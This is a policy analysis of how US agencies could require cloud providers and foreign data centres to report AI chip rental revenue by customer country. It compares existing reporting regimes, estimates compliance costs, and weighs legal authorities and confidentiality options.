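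Section 13(r)'s effect on business with Iran is harder to know. Sanctions became much stricter at about the time it took effect, so companies had other reasons to leave, and there is little public evidence that the notices themselves led to sanctions. The law does show that Congress can require a foreign company to disclose its dealings in a third country if the company has chosen to raise money in the United States. Such a requirement would cover foreign cloud firms with US-listed shares, such as Nebius, but not Datasection, whose shares trade in Tokyo.

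### Shipment filings

Exporters of physical goods already tell the government who will receive them. Under the Foreign Trade Regulations, an exporter or its agent must electronically file the details of most shipments worth more than $2,500 before the goods leave the United States. Shipments that need an export licence require a filing whatever their value. The filing lists the goods, their value, the country of destination and the "ultimate consignee", the foreign party that receives them.

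The exporter must also classify the consignee as a direct consumer, government body, reseller, or other/unknown. The reseller category lets officials see that the goods will probably move again, even if the exporter doesn't know where. It is a simple version of the column that country totals of cloud revenue need for customers who rent capacity to others.

But the ultimate consignee is often not the person who uses the goods. If Aivres had shipped INF Tech's chips directly from California, it could truthfully have named Indosat as the consignee, because Indosat received them in Jakarta and INF Tech never received a shipment. The filing also covers only the time of export, so it would not show if the data centre found a new tenant years later and the chips stayed where they were.

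Export filings help BIS choose which foreign buyers to inspect. They also give prosecutors another possible charge, since knowingly filing false export information is a crime. Prosecutors can use this charge when they can show that the paperwork was false but not exactly where the chips went. If the law set a similar penalty for knowingly reporting false country totals, prosecutors could use it against cloud providers in the same way.

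### Encryption reports

BIS runs a periodic reporting scheme that resembles a customer-level report. The US government once strictly controlled exports of encryption software and equipment because they could hide communications from its intelligence agencies. It later loosened the controls but kept a way to see where some of the more sensitive products went.

Under section 740.17 of the export regulations, companies can export many of these products without applying for a licence each time. For certain products, including some powerful network equipment, they must report their exports to BIS and the National Security Agency twice a year. They give the name and address of each recipient, the product and the quantity.

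An exporter that sells through a distributor or reseller names that firm. It has to name the final user only if it already collects this information as part of its distribution process. Cloud providers could follow the same rule for customers who buy through resellers, so they would not have to investigate every reseller's business. However, a provider could avoid reporting these customers by no longer collecting their names.

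The scheme exempts many sales, including most ordinary consumer products, which keeps the number of reports manageable. There is little public evidence of what the government has learned from them. Their main benefit may have been political, because officials got the reports in return for no longer requiring a licence for each sale. BIS made a similar exchange in the November 2026 rule for shipments to American companies' data centres in the five added countries.

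The table compares what each regime would record about the $400 million in Chinese revenue and what each regime would need before it could replace country totals.

| Regime | What it would record | Who sees each company's figures | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BE-125 survey | $100 million under China | BEA | Subsidiaries' sales, a separate figure for AI chips, GPU-hours, customers' parents and foreign buyers |
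| BEA surveys of foreign subsidiaries | $300 million within the Singapore subsidiary's sales to other foreign markets | BEA | Customer country, quarterly detail on AI chips and foreign buyers |
| Company accounts (ASC 280) | Usually no figure for China | The public | Countries below the materiality threshold, AI chip revenue and a common way to assign countries |
| Form 8975 | $100 million within US revenue and $300 million within Singapore revenue | Tax authorities | Customer country, type of service and quarterly figures |
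| EU public tax reports | Part of a combined total for most countries outside the EU | The public | Customer country, type of service and a separate row for China |
| Section 13(r) | Nothing, unless a customer is under the relevant sanctions | The public | Ordinary business with China, and companies that don't report to the SEC |
| Shipment filings | The chips, if they left the United States, but no rental | US trade and customs agencies, including BIS | Rentals, later changes of use and most shipments between foreign countries |
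| Encryption reports | Nothing, because they cover encryption products | BIS and the National Security Agency | AI chips, rentals and revenue |

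## What reporting would cost

American companies spend about 187,000 hours a year on the BE-125 survey, time that BEA values at $7.2 million. BE-125 is the existing form most like a report of cloud revenue by country, so it is the best starting point for estimating the cost of the new reports. Reports based on invoice addresses would probably cost the whole cloud industry about $1 million a year. Tracing large customers' ultimate parent companies could raise that to about $6 million a year, after a set-up cost of perhaps $17 million.

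### How agencies estimate the burden

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency generally needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it collects information from the public. The government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a current approval number. To get approval, the agency has to estimate how much work the form will cause:

Annual cost = respondents × responses a year × hours per response × hourly wage

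The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *BE-125 Supporting Statement A* (2024) assumes that 2,200 companies file four full reports a year and spend 21 hours on each. At the median hourly wage of accountants and auditors, $38.41, that comes to $7.1 million a year, or about $3,200 per company. Another 600 companies claim exemptions or respond voluntarily, which adds about $92,000. The bureau was still using the 21-hour figure in March 2026.

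The estimated cost depends heavily on the wage used. In its January 2024 proposal for customer identity checks, published in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department doubled wages to cover benefits and overhead, using $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. Doubling the wage used by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in the same way would raise the estimated cost of the BE-125 survey to $14.4 million for the same hours of work. BEA's *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a notice about the same survey, lists the cost to the public as $0, presumably because that line leaves out staff time.

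Estimates of hours can also be badly wrong. The IRS's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request for Form Project* (2019) assumed that 3,120 companies would each spend 90 minutes on Form 8975, the country-by-country tax report, or 4,680 hours in total. By 2023 the estimate was 299,822 hours, 64 times as many, although the number of companies had fallen to 2,045. According to the IRS's *Supporting Statement*, the agency had begun to estimate the hours for the main form and its country schedules separately, and to use counts of actual filings. The average company files about 22 schedules, one for each tax jurisdiction, and each takes about six and a half hours.

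A row in a cloud report should take much less time to fill in than one of those schedules, which cover much more than revenue. But a large provider may have customers in far more than 22 countries.

The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, asked the IRS to add "sales by destination" to Form 8975, which would have meant dividing revenue by customer country. The IRS did not commit to the change and pointed out that the form follows an agreed international template. Had it agreed, large American corporate groups would already have systems for reporting at least their overall revenue by customer country.

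The January 2024 proposal had the widest range of cost estimates, from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The department didn't know how many firms would be affected, so it used 25 for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one. It also varied the hours of work.

BIS published a much narrower proposal in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Companies would have reported quarterly on very large AI training runs and on computing clusters equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. BIS thought that no more than 15 companies were over the thresholds, and expected reporting to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year, or 83 a quarter.

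The most relevant existing estimate for the November 2026 rule is the time it takes to complete a licence application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a separate rule from the same month, estimates that the agency's standard application form takes 29.7 minutes, but finding out who owns a data centre's customers will take far longer.

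| Regime | Source and year | Companies | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BE-125 survey | Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2024 | 2,800 | 187,200 a year | $7.2 million a year |
| Form 8975 | IRS, 2023 | 2,045 | 299,822 a year | About $11.5 million a year at BEA's wage |
| Customer identification proposal | Federal Register, January 2024 | 25 to 1,837 | 245,229 to set up, 84,494 a year to update and certify, and 127,328 for work on resellers and reports | $270,672 to $171.7 million a year |
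| Proposal on AI models and clusters | Federal Register, September 2024 | 0 to 15 | 5,000 a year | About $192,000 a year at BEA's wage |
| November 2026 rule | Bureau of Industry and Security, November 2026 | Depends on who applies | 29.7 minutes per application form | About $19 per form at BEA's wage |

### Why industry expects higher costs

Critics of the 2024 identity checks said they would take far more hours of work than officially estimated. ITIF, a technology think tank, argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that staff would have to check documents by hand, remotely and in many languages, and that most providers were not equipped to do it. ITIF also expected providers to have to check their American customers, because a foreign customer could otherwise avoid the check by claiming to be American.

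The department's own figures suggest there is some support for ITIF's argument. The department estimated that identifying a customer, verifying its identity and keeping the records would take 20 minutes. It also estimated that each provider would spend an average of 274 hours learning about the rule, developing a programme and carrying it out. Even if a provider spent all 274 hours on checks, it could check only about 820 customers. A provider with 100,000 foreign customers would need 33,000 hours, which would cost $3.9 million at the operations manager's rate. The department's highest estimate averages about $93,000 per firm.

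So the official figure may be reasonable for a small firm and far too low for a large one. The gap would be wider if providers also had to check American customers.

The formula also leaves out some costs, such as lost business. If the sign-up delays that ITIF warned about drove away a customer worth $10 million a year, an estimate of staff hours would not include that loss. SIA (2024), the trade association for American chip makers, asked BIS to consider "regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and burden" in its chip controls. Uncertainty can cost a company money in legal advice or postponed sales before it fills in any forms.

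Reports based on invoice addresses would avoid most of these problems, and software could do most of the adding up. Reports based on ultimate parents would again require providers to research individual customers, although a minimum spend would limit how many. At October 2026 prices, $1 million a year rents only about 42 H100s, so BIS would lose little by exempting customers that spend less than that from ownership research.

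### A range for quarterly country totals

The estimates below assume that 25 large US providers and 300 small foreign data centres and resellers would have to report. The figure of 25 is the department's low estimate from 2024. The figure of 300 is a guess, because there is no public count of foreign firms that rent out US-designed AI chips.

Invoice work costs $77 an hour, which is BEA's wage figure doubled to cover benefits and overhead. Ownership research costs $157 an hour, the department's rate for a lawyer. A foreign firm's actual wages could be much higher or lower.

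A large provider needs 300 hours to set up an invoice-based report, slightly more than the department allowed for setting up identity checks. Reporting then takes 21 hours a quarter, the same as for the BE-125 survey. A small firm with few customers needs 40 hours to set up the report and then eight hours a quarter.

For ultimate-parent reports, the large provider also researches 500 customers at four hours each, then 50 new or changed customers every quarter. The small firm researches 20 customers, then five a year. It spends eight hours on each because it has no specialists.

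| Who reports, and by which rule | Set-up hours | Set-up cost | Hours a year afterwards | Cost a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large US provider, invoice address | 300 | $23,000 | 84 | $6,500 |
| One large US provider, ultimate parent | 2,300 | $337,000 | 884 | $132,000 |
| One small foreign firm, invoice address | 40 | $3,100 | 32 | $2,500 |
| One small foreign firm, ultimate parent | 200 | $28,000 | 72 | $8,700 |
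| All 325 firms, invoice address | 19,500 | $1.5 million | 11,700 | $0.9 million |
| All 325 firms, ultimate parent | 117,500 | $16.9 million | 43,700 | $5.9 million |

The invoice figures for large US providers may be too high, because many of these firms already file BE-125. When BEA expanded the survey's service categories, it expected the new codes to add only 45 minutes to each report. A separate line for AI chips might therefore add less than an hour for sales a provider already reports. Gathering GPU-hours and foreign subsidiaries' sales would take longer.

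Small foreign firms account for most of the cost of invoice-based reports, so the total depends heavily on how many there are. With 1,000 of them, the running cost would rise to $2.6 million a year for invoice addresses and $12 million for ultimate parents. Similarly, BEA raised its annual estimate for BE-125 by 42,400 hours in 2024 because it expected more companies to file, although the time per report hadn't changed.

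The least certain number in the estimate for ultimate parents is the time spent researching each customer. If research took the 20 minutes that the department allowed for an identity check, a large provider's first round would cost about $26,000. It would cost $314,000 at four hours per customer and $1.6 million at 20 hours. Most business customers will be easy to trace, but tracing one through a chain of shell companies could take weeks. The row for unknown parents would limit this cost, because a provider could stop after a reasonable search and report that it had not found the owner.

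BIS could also let firms estimate their revenue by country. BEA already allows estimates on BE-125 when exact figures are too much trouble to obtain. An estimated split between France and Germany would do little harm in a report meant to measure Chinese use. BIS would have more reason to insist on exact figures for China and for countries where intermediaries often sign the contracts.

Small firms might spend more on finding out whether they have to report than on reporting. In 2024 the department allowed for 20 to 40 hours of legal advice a year on reports about foreign resellers and customers. Twenty hours would cost $3,140, more than the small firm's running cost for an invoice-based report. A foreign data centre with no American office could easily need that much advice. A short form with a clear threshold, in the main languages of the countries concerned, would probably save such firms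 more money than removing a column or two.

The cost would still be small compared with the revenue firms would report. A data centre with 2,304 chips, the number INF Tech planned to use in Jakarta, would earn about $60 million a year at $3 per GPU-hour. The $8,700 spent on ultimate-parent reports would be about 0.015% of that. For a reseller with $6 million in annual revenue, the share would be 0.15%.

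These estimates could be as wrong as the IRS's first one for Form 8975. If the invoice-based running cost turned out to be 64 times higher, it would be about $58 million a year, which is less than 0.4% of the roughly $16 billion a year that Chinese customers would be paying if King's lower bound is right. Cost is therefore a weak argument against invoice-based totals, though a stronger one against making every provider trace every customer, however small.

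### Firms that already trace owners

The November 2026 rule already requires data centres to check whether their customers have owners in D:5 countries or Macau. For a small foreign data centre that does this properly, the extra cost of an ultimate-parent report might be close to the cost of an invoice-based report, which is about $3,100 to set up and $2,500 a year.

Some of these firms will also need to know how much computing power their Chinese customers use, because the licence requirement depends on it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping computing for customers whose headquarters or parent company is in a D:5 country or Macau separate from the rest. An operator that does this will have most of the information it needs for the China row.

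The rows for other countries could still take some extra work. The rule requires a data centre to establish that a customer has no owner in a D:5 country or Macau. It doesn't require a record of whether the parent is Dutch or Canadian, although the data centre's checks will usually have shown this. If BIS asked for separate figures only for D:5 countries and Macau, and one combined figure for everyone else, firms could use their existing checks almost unchanged.

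Large US providers would save less, because BIS aimed the new restrictions at overseas data centres. A provider may have traced the customers of its Malaysian site but not those of its Virginia site. It could use the same staff and software for both, but would still have to pay to research the Virginia customers.

Some resellers may also be starting from nothing, especially those that own no chips and have left any checks to the data centre.

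### What BIS would have to spend

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) says BE-125 costs the government $981,750 a year, of which $889,250 is for salaries and related overhead. BEA receives about 11,200 responses a year, so each one costs about $88 to process. The 325 firms in the estimate above would send BIS 1,300 reports a year, which would cost about $114,000 a year to process at BEA's average.

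That figure is almost certainly too low. BIS would need its own database and secure filing system, and would spread the cost over far fewer reports. It would also have to question suspicious figures and compare owners' reports with resellers', which takes longer than compiling statistics.

The Commerce Department allowed much more time for reviewing notifications under its 2024 proposal. It assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications a year, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but the Federal Register gives the total as $409,200, which would be right for four hours each. If two officials each spent ten hours on a report, BIS would need 26,000 staff hours a year to review 1,300 country reports, or about 12 or 13 full-time officials at a cost of $2.7 million.

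BIS could manage with fewer officials if software checked the arithmetic and flagged unusual changes. If it flagged 5% of the reports, or 65 a year, and each took 100 hours to investigate, the work would occupy about three officials and cost $665,000 a year, excluding any travel to inspect data centres.

Qualified staff could be harder to find than money. ITIF asked in 2024 whether any part of the government had the resources and expertise to analyse the information that cloud providers would send. BIS has since taken on the licence applications required by the November rule, including those from data centres that need an answer by 17 February 2027. Someone who can judge a data centre's application could also judge an unusual jump in revenue from Singapore, so BIS would probably need the same staff for both. If it started collecting reports before the February deadline, many of the first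 ones could go unread for months.

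## Who could compel the reports and who would see them

The US government could probably collect country totals from American cloud providers under existing laws. It has much less power over a company like Datasection, and would mainly have to rely on controlling the company's supply of chips. The law it uses also determines who may see a firm's figures and whether BIS may use them in an investigation.

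### Laws that reach American providers

#### Export control law

BIS would most naturally compel the reports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind its chip rules. The act lets the Commerce Department require information from Americans and foreigners when it needs that information to carry out the controls. Unlike most agencies, BIS can also issue a rule without first proposing it and waiting for comments. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China took effect the day it appeared in the Federal Register (2026).

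But the 2018 act covers exports, and renting out a chip is still not an export in itself. If the chip is in Malaysia, BIS can argue that it needs the figures to check whether the data centre should have a licence. If the chip is in Virginia, BIS would have to argue that it needs them to see whether its rules are driving Chinese customers to American data centres. That argument is reasonable, but a provider could contest it. The think tank IFP says the Remote Access Security Act would strengthen BIS's position by adding remote access to the 2018 act.

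BIS must keep reports filed under the act from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. BIS investigators can use the reports, and the leaders of the relevant congressional committees can ask to see them.

#### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It also lets the government require reports on those transactions from anyone under US jurisdiction. President Trump used the act for his 2021 order on foreign hackers, which led to the proposed customer identity checks.

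An emergency declared over hacking is an awkward basis for requiring reports of chip rentals. The emergency President Biden declared in August 2023, over China's progress in chips, AI and quantum technology, is more suitable. The Treasury used it to make American investors report certain investments in Chinese AI companies, starting in January 2025. Extending that requirement to chip rentals to Chinese AI companies would be a fairly small change.

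The president must renew each emergency every year, so a reporting duty could lapse before it produced a useful series of figures. The act also has no general secrecy rule like the one in export control law. Unless the government wrote one into the regulation, firms would depend mainly on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information.

#### Industrial surveys and the September 2024 proposal

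The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. BIS relied on this power in September 2024 to propose requiring companies to report regularly on AI models and computing clusters.

The proposal, set out in the Federal Register, covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A company above either threshold would have notified BIS every quarter, including about anything it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. They would have covered:

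- training plans and the protection of the training process
- who owned and held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make it work)
- the results of safety tests, including tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks

A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

Under the proposal, BIS would have asked AI companies mostly about what they were building and little about their customers. The listed topics did not include revenue by country. The threshold for reporting a cluster was about 100,000 H100s, roughly 130 times the size at which a rental to a Chinese customer now requires a licence. Datasection's 15,000 Blackwells would have fallen well below the reporting threshold even if an American company had owned them.

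In January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had told the Commerce Department to collect the reports. No final rule seems to have followed. BIS kept its survey power, which comes from the act and an older order. But Congress renews most of the act for only a few years at a time, and the 2018 renewal ran to September 2025. After that, BIS could use this route only while a later extension was in force.

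If BIS can compel answers, a single survey may be more useful than a permanent rule. BIS already surveys industries this way, usually asking about financial performance and export controls. In January 2024 it sent AI developers a compulsory survey, more than seven months before it proposed regular reports. It could ask the 25 largest US providers for their revenue by customer country in each quarter of 2026. The answers would provide a baseline from before the November rule without committing anyone to permanent reporting.

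A provider might object that BIS would learn little about American defence from Chinese demand for the provider's chips. BIS could reply that chips rented to Chinese companies are unavailable to American ones. The act forbids publishing confidential survey answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence. This rule restricts disclosure outside the government, so it would not obviously stop BIS's export control staff from using the answers.

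#### Securities disclosure

The SEC, the stock market regulator, could require companies to publish cloud revenue by customer country in their accounts, but only companies that report to it. It would have to explain why investors need a figure that is often immaterial to a large company, unless Congress ordered the disclosure, as it did for business with Iran.

Even then, the rule could take years. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose their payments to governments, country by country. A court threw out the first rule in 2013, and Congress cancelled the second in 2017. The SEC adopted a third in December 2020, and companies filed their first reports under it in 2024. Cloud providers would have similar reasons to fight public reporting of their revenue by customer country.

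#### Trade statistics law

BEA could act faster by changing its BE-125 survey. Since 2012, it has been able to set the details of individual surveys through notices instead of new regulations, according to a BEA rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026. It would still need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to add a line for AI chips.

In 2019 BEA dropped questions on contract manufacturing from its survey of American investment abroad because companies found them burdensome and few people used the answers. It could also drop a requirement to research ownership if firms found it too hard.

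The survey law has the strictest secrecy rules of these routes. BEA may use the answers only for statistics and analysis, and the government can't use a company's report to tax, investigate or regulate that company. Reports collected under this law could therefore provide a baseline, but not leads for BIS.

#### A new statute

Congress could avoid most of these problems by writing a law specifically for cloud revenue. The law could cover chips inside the United States, define a customer's country, and specify who sees the reports. But passing a law takes time. The Remote Access Security Act was introduced in April 2025 and took nine months to pass the House, even with support from both parties. A reporting bill might be less controversial because it wouldn't restrict anything, but members who want restrictions may prefer to work on those instead.

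The routes would treat three known companies differently:

| Route | Oracle, a US-listed provider | RiCloud, a US company with a Hong Kong-listed parent | Datasection, listed in Tokyo | Could BIS investigate using one firm's report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control law | Yes, with some doubt about chips in the US | Yes, with the same doubt | Mainly as a condition of getting chips | Yes |
| Emergency powers | Yes | Yes | Only for business under US jurisdiction | If the order allowed it |
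| Industrial survey | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Securities disclosure | Yes | No | No | Yes, because it would be public |
| Trade statistics law | Yes | Yes, if large enough | No | No |
| New statute | Yes | Yes | Mainly as a condition of getting chips | If Congress allowed it |

### Conditions on foreign buyers

A factory in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's AI chips. Because the factory uses American technology, the foreign direct product rule puts the chips under US export controls. The November 2026 rule kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach for AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can therefore set conditions on a sale from Taiwan to Japan even if neither the buyer nor the seller is American.

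#### The 2024 authorisation for trusted data centres

The clearest model for regular reports from foreign operators is the Data Center Validated End User programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created it on 2 October 2024 for data centres in countries to which AI chip exports require a licence, except D:5 countries. Once the US government has approved an operator, suppliers can send it chips without applying for a licence each time.

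In return, the operator can transfer the chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and needs separate permission to send them abroad to someone else. It must also keep records, report to BIS twice a year and notify it of certain changes. BIS could require those reports to include revenue by customer country, although it would learn of a new contract with a Chinese customer sooner if the reports were quarterly.

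The programme's current form is slightly unclear. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan to license AI chip sales worldwide, split the programme into universal and national versions in January 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. IFP still described the data centre programme as operating in 2026, so the original version has presumably returned.

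If it has, the programme may matter more now than in 2024, because operators in the five countries that the November rule added have a strong reason to seek approval in advance. BIS could ask them for country totals without imposing a new duty on every data centre in those countries.

#### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

BIS has already required information from Chinese buyers about remote customers. Under its January 2026 rule, BIS no longer presumes that it will refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips from the United States to China and Macau. It now considers each application separately if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

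The application must list any customers expected to rent the chips remotely who are located in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. The exporter must get the names from the buyer or another party who knows them. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not transfer the weights of models trained on them to a user not named in the licence unless BIS agrees.

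This report lists individual customers and applies an ultimate-parent test, which a country total could also use. It shows that BIS is willing to make a foreign cloud company's customer list a condition of selling it chips. But the list covers intended customers at the time of the application. The rule requires no regular report that would show customers signed later, though BIS could add one to an individual licence. The exporter also doesn't have to state how much each customer will spend or how many GPU-hours it will use.

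The January rule appears to remain in force, since BIS mentioned no change to the policy on H200 sales in its summary of the November rule. But the remote-user list applies to exports to China and Macau, so it would not have covered a Japanese or Indonesian data centre with a Chinese tenant.

#### The Gulf agreements

The United States has also negotiated conditions directly with Gulf countries. After large AI deals in May 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip sales that November to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. The department's announcement did not describe the reports, so it is not publicly known whether they cover customers' countries or revenue. The requirements presumably last as long as the licences.

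Such agreements would be hard to repeat everywhere, and they suit a few very large buyers better than hundreds of small data centres. IFP notes that American officials spent a year in intensive talks with the Emirates before President Trump's visit, and doubts that the government could do this in dozens of countries at once.

#### Buyers that need no licence

Japan is different because most chip sales there need no licence to which BIS could attach a condition. BIS could instead allow sales without a licence only if the buyer reports. For example, a server maker could ship to Datasection without a licence as long as Datasection had agreed to file country totals every quarter. If Datasection stopped filing, the next shipment to it would need a licence. The November rule already does something similar for American companies in the five added countries, except that the supplier files the report.

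Datasection could also promise to get figures from any reseller that rents its chips. That would cover NauNau, which may never buy a chip itself. If NauNau refused, Datasection would have to choose between the contract and easy access to new chips.

An owner that needs no more chips has less to lose by refusing to report. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told legitimate data centre operators that they could keep using their existing chips if they otherwise followed the rules. Six months later, it gave operators with large Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence. BIS could try to impose reporting on existing chips in the same way, but it would do better to get owners to agree to reporting before the chips arrive.

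### Who should see the figures

Publishing every firm's country totals would give researchers a baseline for checking the government's claims about Chinese rentals. Host governments could see business that local operators had not told them about, and outside readers might spot odd changes that a short-staffed BIS had missed. However, firms would have to reveal their customers' spending, sometimes down to a single contract.

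Filing only with BIS would protect that information from competitors. It would also give people who want stricter controls a list of firms whose revenue from China has suddenly grown, which they can't get from a public table of national totals. But outsiders would have to trust the administration's account of the figures. The reports might also go beyond BIS, since the Treasury and the National Security Council, which wrote the November rule, would want to know whether it was working.

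Statistics that BIS can't use for enforcement would suit companies best. They might also produce more honest answers, because a firm unsure who owns a customer could write "unknown" without inviting an investigation. A firm deliberately hiding Chinese customers would probably lie either way. The protection could improve the baseline data from other firms, but it would also deny BIS any leads.

#### Confidential filing and delayed totals

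Under one compromise, firms would file confidentially with BIS every quarter, and BIS would publish only combined totals a year later. For example, firms might report on the first quarter of 2027 by the end of April, and BIS would publish the total in spring 2028. BIS could act on the reports in the meantime, and congressional committees could request them.

A combined total can still reveal roughly how much a dominant firm earns. Suppose all providers earn $4 billion from Chinese customers in a quarter. The largest earns $3.2 billion, the next largest $600 million and the rest $200 million. The second firm can subtract its own revenue from the total and work out that the largest earned at most $3.4 billion, about 6% above the true figure.

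A delay reduces the harm if prices or customers have changed. It helps less with long contracts, because last year's bill may be almost the same as this year's.

BIS could publish a range in such cases. IFP suggests something similar for measuring an American programme to promote AI exports. Data centres would report once a year how busy they were, in bands of ten percentage points. IFP wants any reporting for the programme to use coarse, combined data that companies already collect, and to reveal no customer information. If BIS published "$3 billion to $5 billion" in the example, the second firm could work out only that the largest earned less than $4.4 billion. But revenue from China could then fall from $4.9 billion to $3.1 billion, a drop of 37%, without changing the published range. Researchers would miss the kind of effect they hoped to measure, so BIS should use ranges only where an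 exact total would reveal confidential information.

This compromise would give supporters of country totals most of what they want and answer the complaint that competitors would see the figures. It wouldn't satisfy firms that worry mainly about BIS seeing the figures, or people who want the government to know customers' names. BIS could, however, ask for the names once a report looked suspicious.

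Splitting the work between two agencies might come closer to an agreement. American providers would report to BEA under its secrecy rules, and foreign buyers would report to BIS as a condition of getting chips. BEA could not share the American providers' reports with BIS, but BIS could pass the foreign reports to BEA, which would remove the double counting and publish one total.

BIS would lose little from this for rentals inside the United States, because it has no power to refuse them. It would lose more for American companies' data centres abroad, where a large Chinese rental now needs a licence. The companies could also send BIS reports on those data centres, on the same terms as foreign companies. That would weaken the complaint that Washington was demanding more from Japanese and Malaysian companies than from its own.
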